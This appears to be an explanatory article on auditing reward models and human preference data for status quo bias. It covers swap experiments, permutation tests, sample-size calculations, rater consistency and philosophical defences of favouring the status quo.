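Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model's confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability it gives to the better response. If its confidence is 0.80 on the original item and 0.74 on the altered one, the paired difference is 0.06. Items vary widely in difficulty, and subtracting within each item removes that variation.

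The effect size is the average of the paired differences divided by their standard deviation. With an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.10, it is 0.3.

Zang and colleagues use a sign-flip permutation test to judge whether such an effect could be luck. If the alteration does nothing systematic, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the test statistic (the effect size times the square root of the number of items), and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random results that equal or exceed the real one, with one added to both the numerator and the denominator so that it can never be zero. If there are ten items and all their differences are positive, only one of the 1,024 possible sign patterns gives a result that large, so the p-value is about 0.001.

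The usual t-test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, at least in small samples, but Zang and colleagues found that the differences often don't. Sign-flipping avoids that assumption, though it requires the differences to be symmetric around zero when the swap has no effect.

The researchers tested ten alterations. Five affect the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link and typing errors. Five affect the responses: extra length, Markdown formatting, synonyms, translation, and translation combined with formatting. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the researchers controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported effects that are false.

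The standard way to do this is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.05. The last p-value under its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. If the p-values begin 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030 and the other six are above 0.05, the first three count. The fourth doesn't because its limit is 0.020, although it would pass the usual 0.05 threshold if it were the only test. Zang and colleagues use a variant that relaxes the limits for groups of tests where real effects seem to be common.

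They ran the tests on 26 reward models. These are some of the effect sizes on chat questions, with an asterisk where the loss of confidence was significant:

| Reward model | Irrelevant username | Synonyms | Translation | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.502* | 0.328* | 0.550* | 0.013 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.188* | 0.449* | 0.549* | −0.489 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.182 | 0.077 |

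Adding a meaningless username after the prompt lowered the first model's confidence by half a standard deviation. Synonyms and translation caused the most widespread problems. Most models were more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, and questions about pensions are much more like chat than code.

Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train two policies each, one on clean prompts and one on altered prompts. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the policy trained on altered prompts did against the one trained on clean prompts (a rank correlation of −0.88).

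The −0.489 in the table has no asterisk, although another model's effect of 0.490 was highly significant. This is because Markdown made the Skywork model much more confident, and the test detects only decreases in confidence. A one-sided test is reasonable for Zang and colleagues' purpose, but a default swap can have an effect in either direction, so the auditor needs a two-sided test. This counts every random version whose statistic is at least as far from zero as the real one.

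An auditor should also measure the margin instead of confidence, as in the default swap. In Mohammadi's tests, one Gemma model never assigned the cheaper flight a probability above 0.001, however many blank lines followed the question, but its log-odds varied over a range of 5.19.

### Putting the audit together

A sound default swap can combine these methods. In the pension example, a natural prompt mentions the user's own plan first, so the current plan is always the one mentioned first. The auditor should therefore write each template in both orders. If the default effect appears to be 1.0 when the current plan comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the default effect is 0.7 (half the sum) and the pull toward whichever plan comes first is 0.3 (half the difference). The auditor should also swap the labels, so that each plan is called "Plan 1" half the time. Varying which plan is current,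 which comes first and which is called "Plan 1" gives eight prompts per template, and scoring two responses to each gives 16 scores.

The auditor should next add a control that changes the wording as much as the swap does but has no bearing on which plan is better. For example, the prompt could say that one plan's leaflet is blue and the other's is green, and the auditor could swap the colours. If this moves the margin as far as swapping the word "current" does, the reward model is reacting to rearranged words. Smaller rewordings, such as "I am" for "I'm", show how much the margin varies with trivial changes. The auditor should also include a few items where one plan is better in every respect, as Oh and Demberg did, to confirm that the reward model's scores depend on what the prompt says.

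How many pairs are enough? For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual approximation is:

pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) / effect size)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes (2.8 / 0.2)² = 196 pairs. An effect of 0.5 takes about 31, and one of 0.1 takes 784. The hypothetical lean among raters described earlier would produce a default effect of only 0.12 in the margin. If the measured effects had a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be 0.08 standard deviations, and the auditor would need 1,225 pairs. Testing ten kinds of swap at once also requires more pairs, because each kind has to meet a stricter significance threshold.

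The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Fourteen templates with 14 sets of names and amounts make 196 pairs, but pairs from the same template share its quirks. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, the 196 pairs carry as much information as 196 / (1 + 13 × 0.3) = 40 independent ones. Writing 196 different templates and averaging the eight prompts within each is much better. An auditor who reuses templates should flip the signs of all pairs from the same template together in the permutation test.

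Mohammadi advises listing the edits, and saying which ones should matter, before the model answers anything. With 1,024 wordings to choose from, a researcher could easily find one that gives the hoped-for result, even without meaning to.

### One reward model, three test sets

A result can have good statistics and still depend on the questions used to test it. ArmoRM, an open reward model, combines 19 scores, with labels such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "verbosity", into one reward. An informal audit checked whether each score, called a head, favoured the response that people had preferred. A head passed if it did so on at least 65% of pairs, with a positive effect size and a statistically significant result.

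On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, one of the 19 heads passed. On RewardBench, 17 passed. On pairs built from HelpSteer2, in which people had rated each response separately for several qualities, 18 passed. The "readability" head was the only one to pass on HH-RLHF and the only one to fail on HelpSteer2.

For example, the "verbosity" head agreed with people on 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but on 95% of the HelpSteer2 pairs in which verbosity differed and other qualities were nearly equal. The head could detect verbosity well, but the people who chose between the HH-RLHF responses had other reasons for their choices and may have preferred shorter responses. An auditor with only one of these datasets would have judged the head broken or excellent, depending on which one.

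A default effect can also depend on the test set, as GPT-4o's opposite results on the budget question and the management scenarios suggest. So the auditor should use templates that cover the kinds of question the policy will face, publish them with the results, and report each topic separately, with enough templates per topic to detect an effect.

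## How can the human preference data be audited?

A default effect in a reward model may come from its raters. An auditor can check for this by searching existing preference data and counting how often raters chose a response that keeps the current arrangement over one that changes it. This requires no new labels, but it can't distinguish bias from a preference for good advice. To distinguish them, the auditor can collect new labels in a swap study, in which new raters judge the same responses under prompts that differ only in which option is current.

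### Counting what raters already chose

Suppose an auditor finds 200 pairs in which one response recommends keeping the user's current arrangement and the other recommends changing it. Raters chose "keep" in 120 pairs (60%), a log-odds margin of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. This margin is the sum of the difference in the options' merits and the default effect. The auditor can't separate the two by subtraction, because each prompt appears with only one option as the current one and there is no margin for the swapped version. The raters may have a default effect of 0.41, or none if "keep" was slightly better advice on average.

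Keeping the current plan could well have been the better choice. People tend to end up with arrangements that suit them, so a user who cares about fees has probably already picked a cheap plan. Switching may also have drawbacks that the prompt doesn't mention. But if raters favored keeping the plan 50% of the time, that wouldn't rule out bias either. People who ask about switching often have a reason to switch, and a bias toward keeping could offset the stronger case for switching.

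Auditing the preference data requires only the prompts, the responses, the choices and a way to label each response. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit for this. A language model marks which response in each pair shows more of a trait, such as confidence, and the toolkit compares those marks with the human choices. Users can add their own traits, so an auditor could add "keeps the current arrangement". According to a footnote in the paper, the results show correlation and can't establish what caused the raters' choices or what the raters intended.

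The toolkit's main score, strength, would be close to zero for a default effect because it multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. With chance at 50%, agreement of 60% counts as (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. If only 200 of 80,000 pairs are relevant, the strength is 0.2 × 200 / 80,000 = 0.0005. By contrast, Findeis and colleagues found a strength of 0.17 for structured formatting in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. An auditor should therefore report agreement calculated only on the relevant pairs.

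Even then, 200 pairs can reliably detect only a share of about 60% or more. Detecting the 53% in the earlier example would take about 2,180 pairs.

Some datasets can't show a default effect, because both responses in a pair nearly always recommend the same thing. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. The method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break text into features people can interpret, so nobody has to name the features in advance.

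### Five features that reward models overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* combines a search of training data with tests of the reward models trained on it. It covers five response features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then reverse the exaggeration in a second rewrite, following the RATE method. In one example, GPT-4o turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

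Four reward models scored the pairs, and three chatbots also judged them. Three people judged each pair too, and the majority view counted as the human preference. (For vagueness, the three people were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge.)

Overall, the models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and they disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. The results varied a lot by feature. Reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

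The researchers then searched 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one response was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the reward models learned these imbalances as shortcuts. That is plausible, but they didn't train a reward model on balanced data from the start to see whether the preference disappeared.

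The jargon figures also show that a search can mislead. Raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, but people preferred it only about a fifth of the time when the rest of the answer stayed much the same. An auditor who had only the first figure would have concluded that people like jargon. The responses with jargon in the training data may also have been more expert. The raters and questions were different too, and the researchers suspect that people notice a feature more when it is isolated.

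To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in which the response without the feature always wins. These are the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Feature | Preference for the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
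|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. But the intervals for the change in disagreement exclude zero only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models hadn't been overvaluing structure or sycophancy compared with people, and disagreement on those two features rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection.

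### Adding a sixth feature

"Keeps the current state" could be a sixth feature. The search would work much as before. A language model would read each training pair and answer three questions:

- Does the user describe a current arrangement and a possible change to it?
- Does the chosen response recommend keeping the arrangement?
- Does the rejected response recommend keeping it?

Each response would need a label for whether it recommends keeping the existing arrangement, with an "unclear" option because many responses just list pros and cons. The auditor would then count the pairs in which only one response recommends keeping the arrangement, and calculate how often raters chose that response.

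The rewriting step would have to change because, unlike length or jargon, whether a response keeps the current state depends on the prompt as well as the response. "Choose the guaranteed plan" means staying for a user who already has that plan and switching for a user who doesn't. If GPT-4o rewrote a response to recommend staying, it would reverse the advice, and the two versions would differ in quality. The auditor should instead keep both responses the same and change which plan the prompt calls current.

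The audit would also need a different measure of error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* counts a reward model as wrong when it disagrees with most people. Like an accuracy test, that measure would miss a bias that people and the reward model share. So the auditor should give people and the reward model the same swapped prompts and report a default effect for each.

Repairing the data by adding preference pairs would also require a second version of each prompt, because if "keep" lost in every added pair, the reward model could learn to favor change.

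### Running a swap study

In a swap study, a random half of the raters see a prompt in which the user has the guaranteed plan, and the other half see one in which the user has the index fund. Both groups choose between the same two responses. No rater sees both versions of an item, since that would reveal the study's purpose.

Suppose 58% of raters prefer the response recommending the guaranteed plan when that plan is the current one, and 46% prefer it when the index fund is the current one. The margins, in log-odds, are log(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32 and log(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16. The raters' default effect is half the difference, or 0.24, and the effect of the responses' merits is half the sum, or 0.08. Better advice or more fluent writing can't explain the 0.24, because the responses are identical under both prompts.

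Detecting a 53% preference for the current option would again take about 2,180 labels. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $0.50 per label in a costing example, which would put the total at about $1,090. Labels from the same rater or about the same item aren't fully independent, so the number needed should be higher. Writing good swapped prompts also takes skilled work.

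The auditor should record who gave each label and when, which version they saw, and the order of the responses. Published datasets often lack some of this information. HelpSteer2, for instance, originally contained only the average of five raters' scores, though an update added the individual scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey and argues for releasing each rater's labels.

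### Do raters have a preference to record?

A swap study assumes that raters have some view of the merits, which the label "current" then shifts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect a real preference at all. They divide responses from raters into four kinds and give examples from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots in which some people rated the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale:

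| Kind of response | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 |
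| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't show how common each kind is among labels in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ones. The classification also depended on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange.

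They propose four checks for consistency. The first three test whether a rater gives the same answer when an item is repeated later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and when the two responses swap places. The fourth tests whether the rater takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value. Repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost of labelling.

For wording, they used Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent:

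| Subject of the pair | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Gap between the average scores |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 1.1 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 14.9 |

The last two pairs look alike if you count only inconsistent raters, but they would affect a reward model very differently. On the app question, people moved in both directions and the changes nearly cancelled out. On the reactor question, they moved mostly in the same direction, and more labels wouldn't remove a gap like that. An audit of preference data should therefore measure the average shift as well as how many raters contradict themselves. (The reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent, though. One asks how to ignore alarms and the other how to suppress automatic shutdown, and a single researcher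 decided that they meant the same.)

### The 18.6% and the 15 people

Excluding the less consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, according to the appendix of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper. They simulated votes by five raters at a time, counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50, and compared the verdicts with those from votes drawn from all raters. Excluding the more consistent half instead changed 11 verdicts. The paper's best-known figure, that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, seems to combine the two counts, which total 28, or 18.7%.

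The choice of prompts and chance could also have inflated the result. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, with 64% of them aimed at the middle of the harm range, where a small shift can change the verdict. Halves chosen at random would also have flipped some verdicts, but the appendix reports no comparison with them.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90 may look inconsistent when they are just responding to severity. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering can therefore shift the labels in a particular direction, but this result doesn't show that the shifted labels are more accurate.

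Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own framing survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts about harm. The average shift was 17.7 points, and only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. The survey is far too small to estimate how strongly wording affects raters.

The survey's figures are also barely consistent with each other. With a standard deviation of 11.5, the two shifts would be about 26 and 10 points, but the survey reports that only about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more. For the average to move by 26, those two would have had to move across almost the whole scale while everyone else moved by nearly 15. One of the rewordings was the app question, on which the average shift among 90 raters in the larger dataset was only 1.1 points. The survey is useful mainly as a design to repeat with several hundred people. A repeat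 would also need new items, because the survey's rewordings don't reverse gains and losses or change which option is current.

### Asking raters to explain themselves

Wu's experiment suggests that asking raters why they chose "keep" wouldn't reveal much. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. People reported only 18 of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

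One person was shown two responses to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it for being specific and accurate.

The explanations weren't all inventions. Wu sorted them by which response they drew on:

| Explanation | Share of the 200 swaps |
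|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9.0% |
| Drew on the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Drew on the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

So about a third of the explanations still reflected the original choice, although the person hadn't objected to the swap. Some people may have noticed the swap without saying so, and the page showed only one response, so they couldn't compare the two again. But an auditor would have had trouble telling which explanations were genuine, because those given after an unnoticed swap were about as long and took about as long to write.

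A rater's honest explanation can leave out the real cause of a choice. Wu recalls an older experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. Similarly, a rater who favours a pension plan because it is the current one may say that the response was clear and sensible. Explanations can still help an auditor find confusing instructions or misread prompts, but a swap study is a much better test of what caused the choice.

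Replacing raters with language models doesn't solve this problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this 1.5% of the time when it could see its earlier reasoning, and 51.7% of the time when it could see only its choice.

Nobody normally swaps raters' choices, so the 91% isn't an error rate for ordinary preference data. When Wu deliberately reversed a random 10% of labels, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. In the smaller model, reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the widest gaps. Questions about keeping or changing an arrangement are often close, so mistakes in them could do disproportionate harm.

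Random labeling mistakes would weaken a bias that raters share, but they wouldn't create a default effect. If raters choose "keep" 53% of the time and a random 10% of their labels are reversed, the share falls to 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1 = 52.4%.

### Consistent raters can share an anchor

A rater whose choices depend entirely on the default would pass all four consistency checks. Someone who always prefers the advice to keep what the user already has would give the same answer when an item is repeated a week later, when the responses swap places, and when the prompt is reworded without changing which plan is current. They would also favor the current plan for both mortgages and pensions. Two raters with this habit would always agree, so high agreement between raters doesn't rule out this bias either. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for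 a valid preference.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can make the bias worse. Suppose 100 raters judge evenly matched questions. Eighty have no view and choose at random, while 20 always choose "keep". Together they choose "keep" 60% of the time. The auditor then repeats four questions and removes everyone who contradicts themselves. Someone choosing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing, so about 5 of the 80 remain, along with all 20 biased raters. These 25 choose "keep" 90% of the time. Real raters are less extreme, but an auditor should still run the swap before and after any filtering.

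Raters may share a bias because it is common among people, because they follow the same guidelines, such as being careful with financial advice, or because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed an audit of working conditions. They suspect that low pay, heavy workloads and distressing material push raters' choices in the same direction. Their main prediction is that the longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they favour responses that offer unconditional emotional support.

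This audit would need records of who rated what and when, what each rater had already seen, how long they had been working and what other tasks they had done. Companies rarely release these. Without full records, an outsider could estimate session length from timestamps, and exposure to sensitive material from the share of sensitive prompts. The auditor would then look for preferences that drift during a session or change among many raters at once.

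Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal has no results yet, and it isn't about defaults. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and they say there is much less about people who compare responses. Their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of one language model, but it couldn't show whether raters' working conditions caused that style.

A swap study needs more raters when those in the same group tend to give similar labels. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the average of their labels is only as precise as an average from 48 independent raters. An auditor should therefore recruit from several companies and countries, and show both versions of each item within every group.

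A swap study could also test whether working conditions affect the default effect. The auditor would spread swapped items through each shift in random order and calculate the effect for each hour. If the effect rose from 0.1 in the first hour to 0.4 in the last, the cause could be tiredness, boredom or practice, but not a change in the kinds of question, because the order was random. To tell these causes apart, the auditor could give some raters longer breaks and others more varied work.

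## What does a swap effect, or its absence, prove?

Suppose a well-controlled audit finds that a reward model has a default effect of 1.0 on questions about pension plans. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what "status quo bias" means. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) defines it as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, which may or may not be rational. A preference that would vanish if the option weren't the status quo is good evidence of this tendency, and a label swap tests for such a preference. Bostrom and Ord define the bias as an inappropriate preference for the status quo. A swap alone can't show that a preference is inappropriate, because there might be a good reason for it.

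Bostrom and Ord illustrate the difference with an experiment in which some students received a mug and others a chocolate bar. When offered a trade, about 90% kept what they had, although we would expect about half to prefer the other gift. Bostrom and Ord don't count this as a clear case of bias, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts. Attachment can also justify the advice a reward model scores, since "keep it" may be good advice for someone who would miss what they have. An auditor can remove this reason by stating in the prompt that the user's employer assigned the plan this morning and the user hasn't looked at it yet.

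### Somebody chose the default

If a government makes everyone an organ donor unless they object, people can infer that it approves of donation. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and concludes that default effects arise partly because a default reveals the policymaker's attitude. A reward model that favours a default for this reason is treating it as a recommendation, as many employees in Madrian and Shea's study did.

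To test this explanation, the auditor can vary how the default came about. In three versions of the pension prompt, the plan for new employees is chosen by independent experts, a coin toss, or a salesperson on commission. The default effects might be 1.3, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. We would expect the drop of 0.9 from experts to coin toss if the default carried information, but that would not explain the 0.4 that remains with the coin toss.

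If the effect were 1.0 in all three versions, either the reward model doesn't treat the default as advice or it ignored the sentence about who chose it. Scoring two extra responses, "Experts chose your plan" and "A coin toss chose your plan", would show whether it ignored that sentence. The coin toss also has to be recent, because someone who has kept a plan for ten years has given some evidence that it suits them, however they got it.

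### What the wording gives away

Frames can carry information too. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent descriptions are not always "information equivalent", which requires that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Responding differently to two descriptions counts as irrational only if they are information equivalent.

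Minced beef is the standard example. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that "75% lean" may imply that beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" may imply that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who prefers the first description might be making a sensible guess about how this beef compares with other beef. Similarly, a surgeon who mentions the 10% of patients who die, rather than the 90% who survive, may be trying to warn the patient.

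For a gain–loss reversal, it therefore isn't enough to show that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead. The auditor should also make the choice of words uninformative, for example by saying that a computer picks one of two standard descriptions at random. This matters especially when the user supplies the frame. Someone who writes "I'm losing £200 a year by staying" may mind the fees more than someone who writes "I'd gain £200 a year by switching", and good advice should take that into account. If a framing effect of 0.6 falls to 0.1 when a form generates the sentence at random, most of the original effect probably came from an inference about the user.

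### When waiting is worth something

Transition costs and risk can justify keeping the status quo, as they can in the reversal test. The effort of deciding can also justify it, which is why Nebel always cycles to a place by the same route. Choi, Laibson and colleagues add in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* that opting out of a default is easier at some times than others, so it can make sense to wait.

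It can also pay to wait when a change is irreversible. Suppose a new pension plan will turn out to be worth £1,000 more or £1,000 less than the old one, with equal probability, and the user will find out which in a year. Ignore any difference between the plans during that year:

| | Average gain from switching now | Average gain from staying for now |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can return to the old plan, but the new one stays open | £0 | £500 |
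| Anyone can return to the old plan, but the new one closes tonight | £500 | £0 |

In the first case, a user who stays can wait for the news and switch only if it is good. In the second, a user who switches can go back if the news is bad. If a reward model gives credit for keeping options open, it should therefore score staying higher in the first case and switching higher in the second. If it scores staying higher by the same margin in both, irreversibility doesn't explain the gap.

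People may also have adapted to what they have. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of California electricity customers, in which 60.2% of those with reliable power preferred their existing price and reliability, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred to keep their unreliable service and 5.8% wanted the reliable one. But the households were not assigned to their services at random, and those with frequent power cuts may already have bought generators, or may have cared less about reliability in the first place.

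A thought experiment of Nebel's removes most of these complications. A genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The road signs reverse by magic, drivers wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right, and nobody makes more mistakes than before. Suppose, too, that the original choice of the left was as arbitrary as a coin flip. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. An auditor could pair this story with one about a country that drives on the right, and neither information nor switching costs could easily explain a default effect. (An arbitrary origin doesn't prove that a practice has no merits now, as Nebel points out, so the story still has to rule out later advantages.)

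What a developer should do about a default effect depends on what explains it. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies policymakers who see a default effect but don't know whether it reflects a real preference or a mistake. The best policy tends toward a default that few people need to leave if the effect is a preference, and toward making people choose actively if it is a mistake. A developer who sees only a default effect of 1.0 has the same problem, since removing it could make the advice better or worse.

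### Doing harm and allowing it

On many moral views, doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction isn't always an omission bias. Nebel imagines that two strangers are drowning and you can save them both only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who will then drown. Most people would object to taking it, partly because she is your mother and partly because killing seems worse than letting die. Nebel suggests that leaving her the lifebuoy may even produce the better outcome overall, if acting rightly is part of what makes an outcome good. A strict consequentialist would reject that, and auditing a reward model can't settle the disagreement.

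An audit can check whether the reward model favors inaction only where a rule against doing harm applies. Such a rule gives no reason to avoid filling in a form about your own pension. If the model's preference for inaction is 1.1 when acting would injure somebody and 0.1 when acting only means ticking a box, that pattern fits the rule. A preference of 1.1 in both kinds of item doesn't fit, because the rule can't explain a preference against ticking a box.

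The auditor also needs to separate out the effect of family ties, and can do this by giving the lifebuoy to a third stranger. That removes the special duty to a mother but keeps the difference between killing and letting die.

### Keeping what already exists

The most direct defence of favouring the status quo is the philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which argues for a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea by imagining that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use its uniquely rare material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view he shouldn't, because the *David* matters as the particular thing it is and not only for its beauty. People can also value a thing for its connection to them, as a bride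 may value her old wedding dress more than a finer one. Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can justify replacing something valuable, but thinks we should still regret the loss.

If this is right, someone can see no improvement in either direction and still pass the reversal test. Nebel argues that raising and lowering human intelligence might both damage something valuable that already exists, such as a culture's way of life. That would be a reason to prefer the present level, though other reasons could outweigh it.

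Cohen's principle is a much weaker defence of a reward model that favours the user's current pension plan. Nebel defends a preference for existing things only in some cases, and doubts that the defence covers even the original recipe for Coca-Cola, because a soft drink isn't valuable for its own sake. A fee schedule isn't valuable for its own sake either. An auditor can therefore compare swaps involving pensions and tariffs with swaps involving sculptures, old libraries and family dogs. Cohen's principle supports a default effect only in the second group, and only when getting the new thing means losing the old one. If the effect is just as strong when the user can have both, the principle doesn't explain it.

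Even in the second group, a thing's history may matter more than the fact that it exists. Pugh and colleagues change the story so that Michelangelo makes *Eve* without harming the *David*, then immediately wants to destroy *Eve* to make something better. Destroying *Eve* then seems much less objectionable, although it already exists and is very beautiful. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that a consequentialist can explain many of these cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* goes further and denies that Cohen's own cases favour his principle over standard views, but offers a different case that does. A matching test would compare a statue finished yesterday with one that a city has admired for centuries.

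The auditor can write a prompt that leaves very little good reason to favor the default: "This morning a coin toss put me in plan A and my colleague in plan B. I haven't opened the paperwork. Changing plans is free, and I can change back whenever I like." If swapping the two plans still gives a default effect of 0.4, it is fair to call that a bias. If the effect was 1.0 in ordinary prompts, the other 0.6 is harder to judge. It may be a response to information and switching costs, but that response could be exaggerated, and nobody knows how much a default ought to count as evidence about a pension.

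### A default effect of zero

A negative result has a different weakness, which comes from the algebra of the swap. Write the reward of a response that recommends an option as:

reward = merit + familiarity + bonus if the option is current

Merit is what the score would be if it depended only on how good the advice was. Familiarity is any extra reward for options that are common in the base model's training text or that raters are used to. For plan A against plan B, the two margins are then:

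m1 = merit gap + familiarity gap + bonus

m2 = merit gap + familiarity gap − bonus

Half the difference is the bonus, and half the sum, which earlier examples called the merits, is the merit gap plus the familiarity gap. Swapping the label can't separate these two gaps, because a guaranteed pension is just as familiar when somebody else has it.

Here are two invented reward models. Plan A is the guaranteed plan, and plan B, the index fund, is slightly better:

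| | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Merit gap (A minus B) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Familiarity gap (A minus B) | 1.3 | 0 |
| Bonus for being current | 0 | 1.0 |
| Margin of A when the user has A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Margin of A when the user has B | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| Measured default effect | 0 | 1.0 |
| Apparent merits | 0.8 | −0.5 |

P passes the audit and Q fails it. But P favours the worse plan for every user, including those who already have the better one, while Q does so only for users who have that plan. A policy trained on P would repeat the error for many users. With the penalty λ at 0.1, a margin of 0.8 would move an evenly split policy to recommending the guaranteed plan more than 99.9% of the time.

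The auditor needs a judgment of merit from another source to see the problem. Pension specialists could supply one, or the prompt could say that both plans will pay the same amount every year. If the reward model takes that sentence into account, the merit gap should be close to zero and the 1.3 should appear on its own. The reversal test also partly addresses the problem, because it requires a reason when a familiar value comes out best.

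A measured zero is also only an estimate. With 196 independent pairs and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval around it is about ±0.21, which includes the default effect of 0.12 that biased raters produced in the earlier example. The result also may not carry over to other questions. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) gave people different versions of standard bias tasks, in studies with 1,279 and 527 participants. They found reason to doubt that different tasks for the same bias measure the same thing.

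### Do raters like what is familiar?

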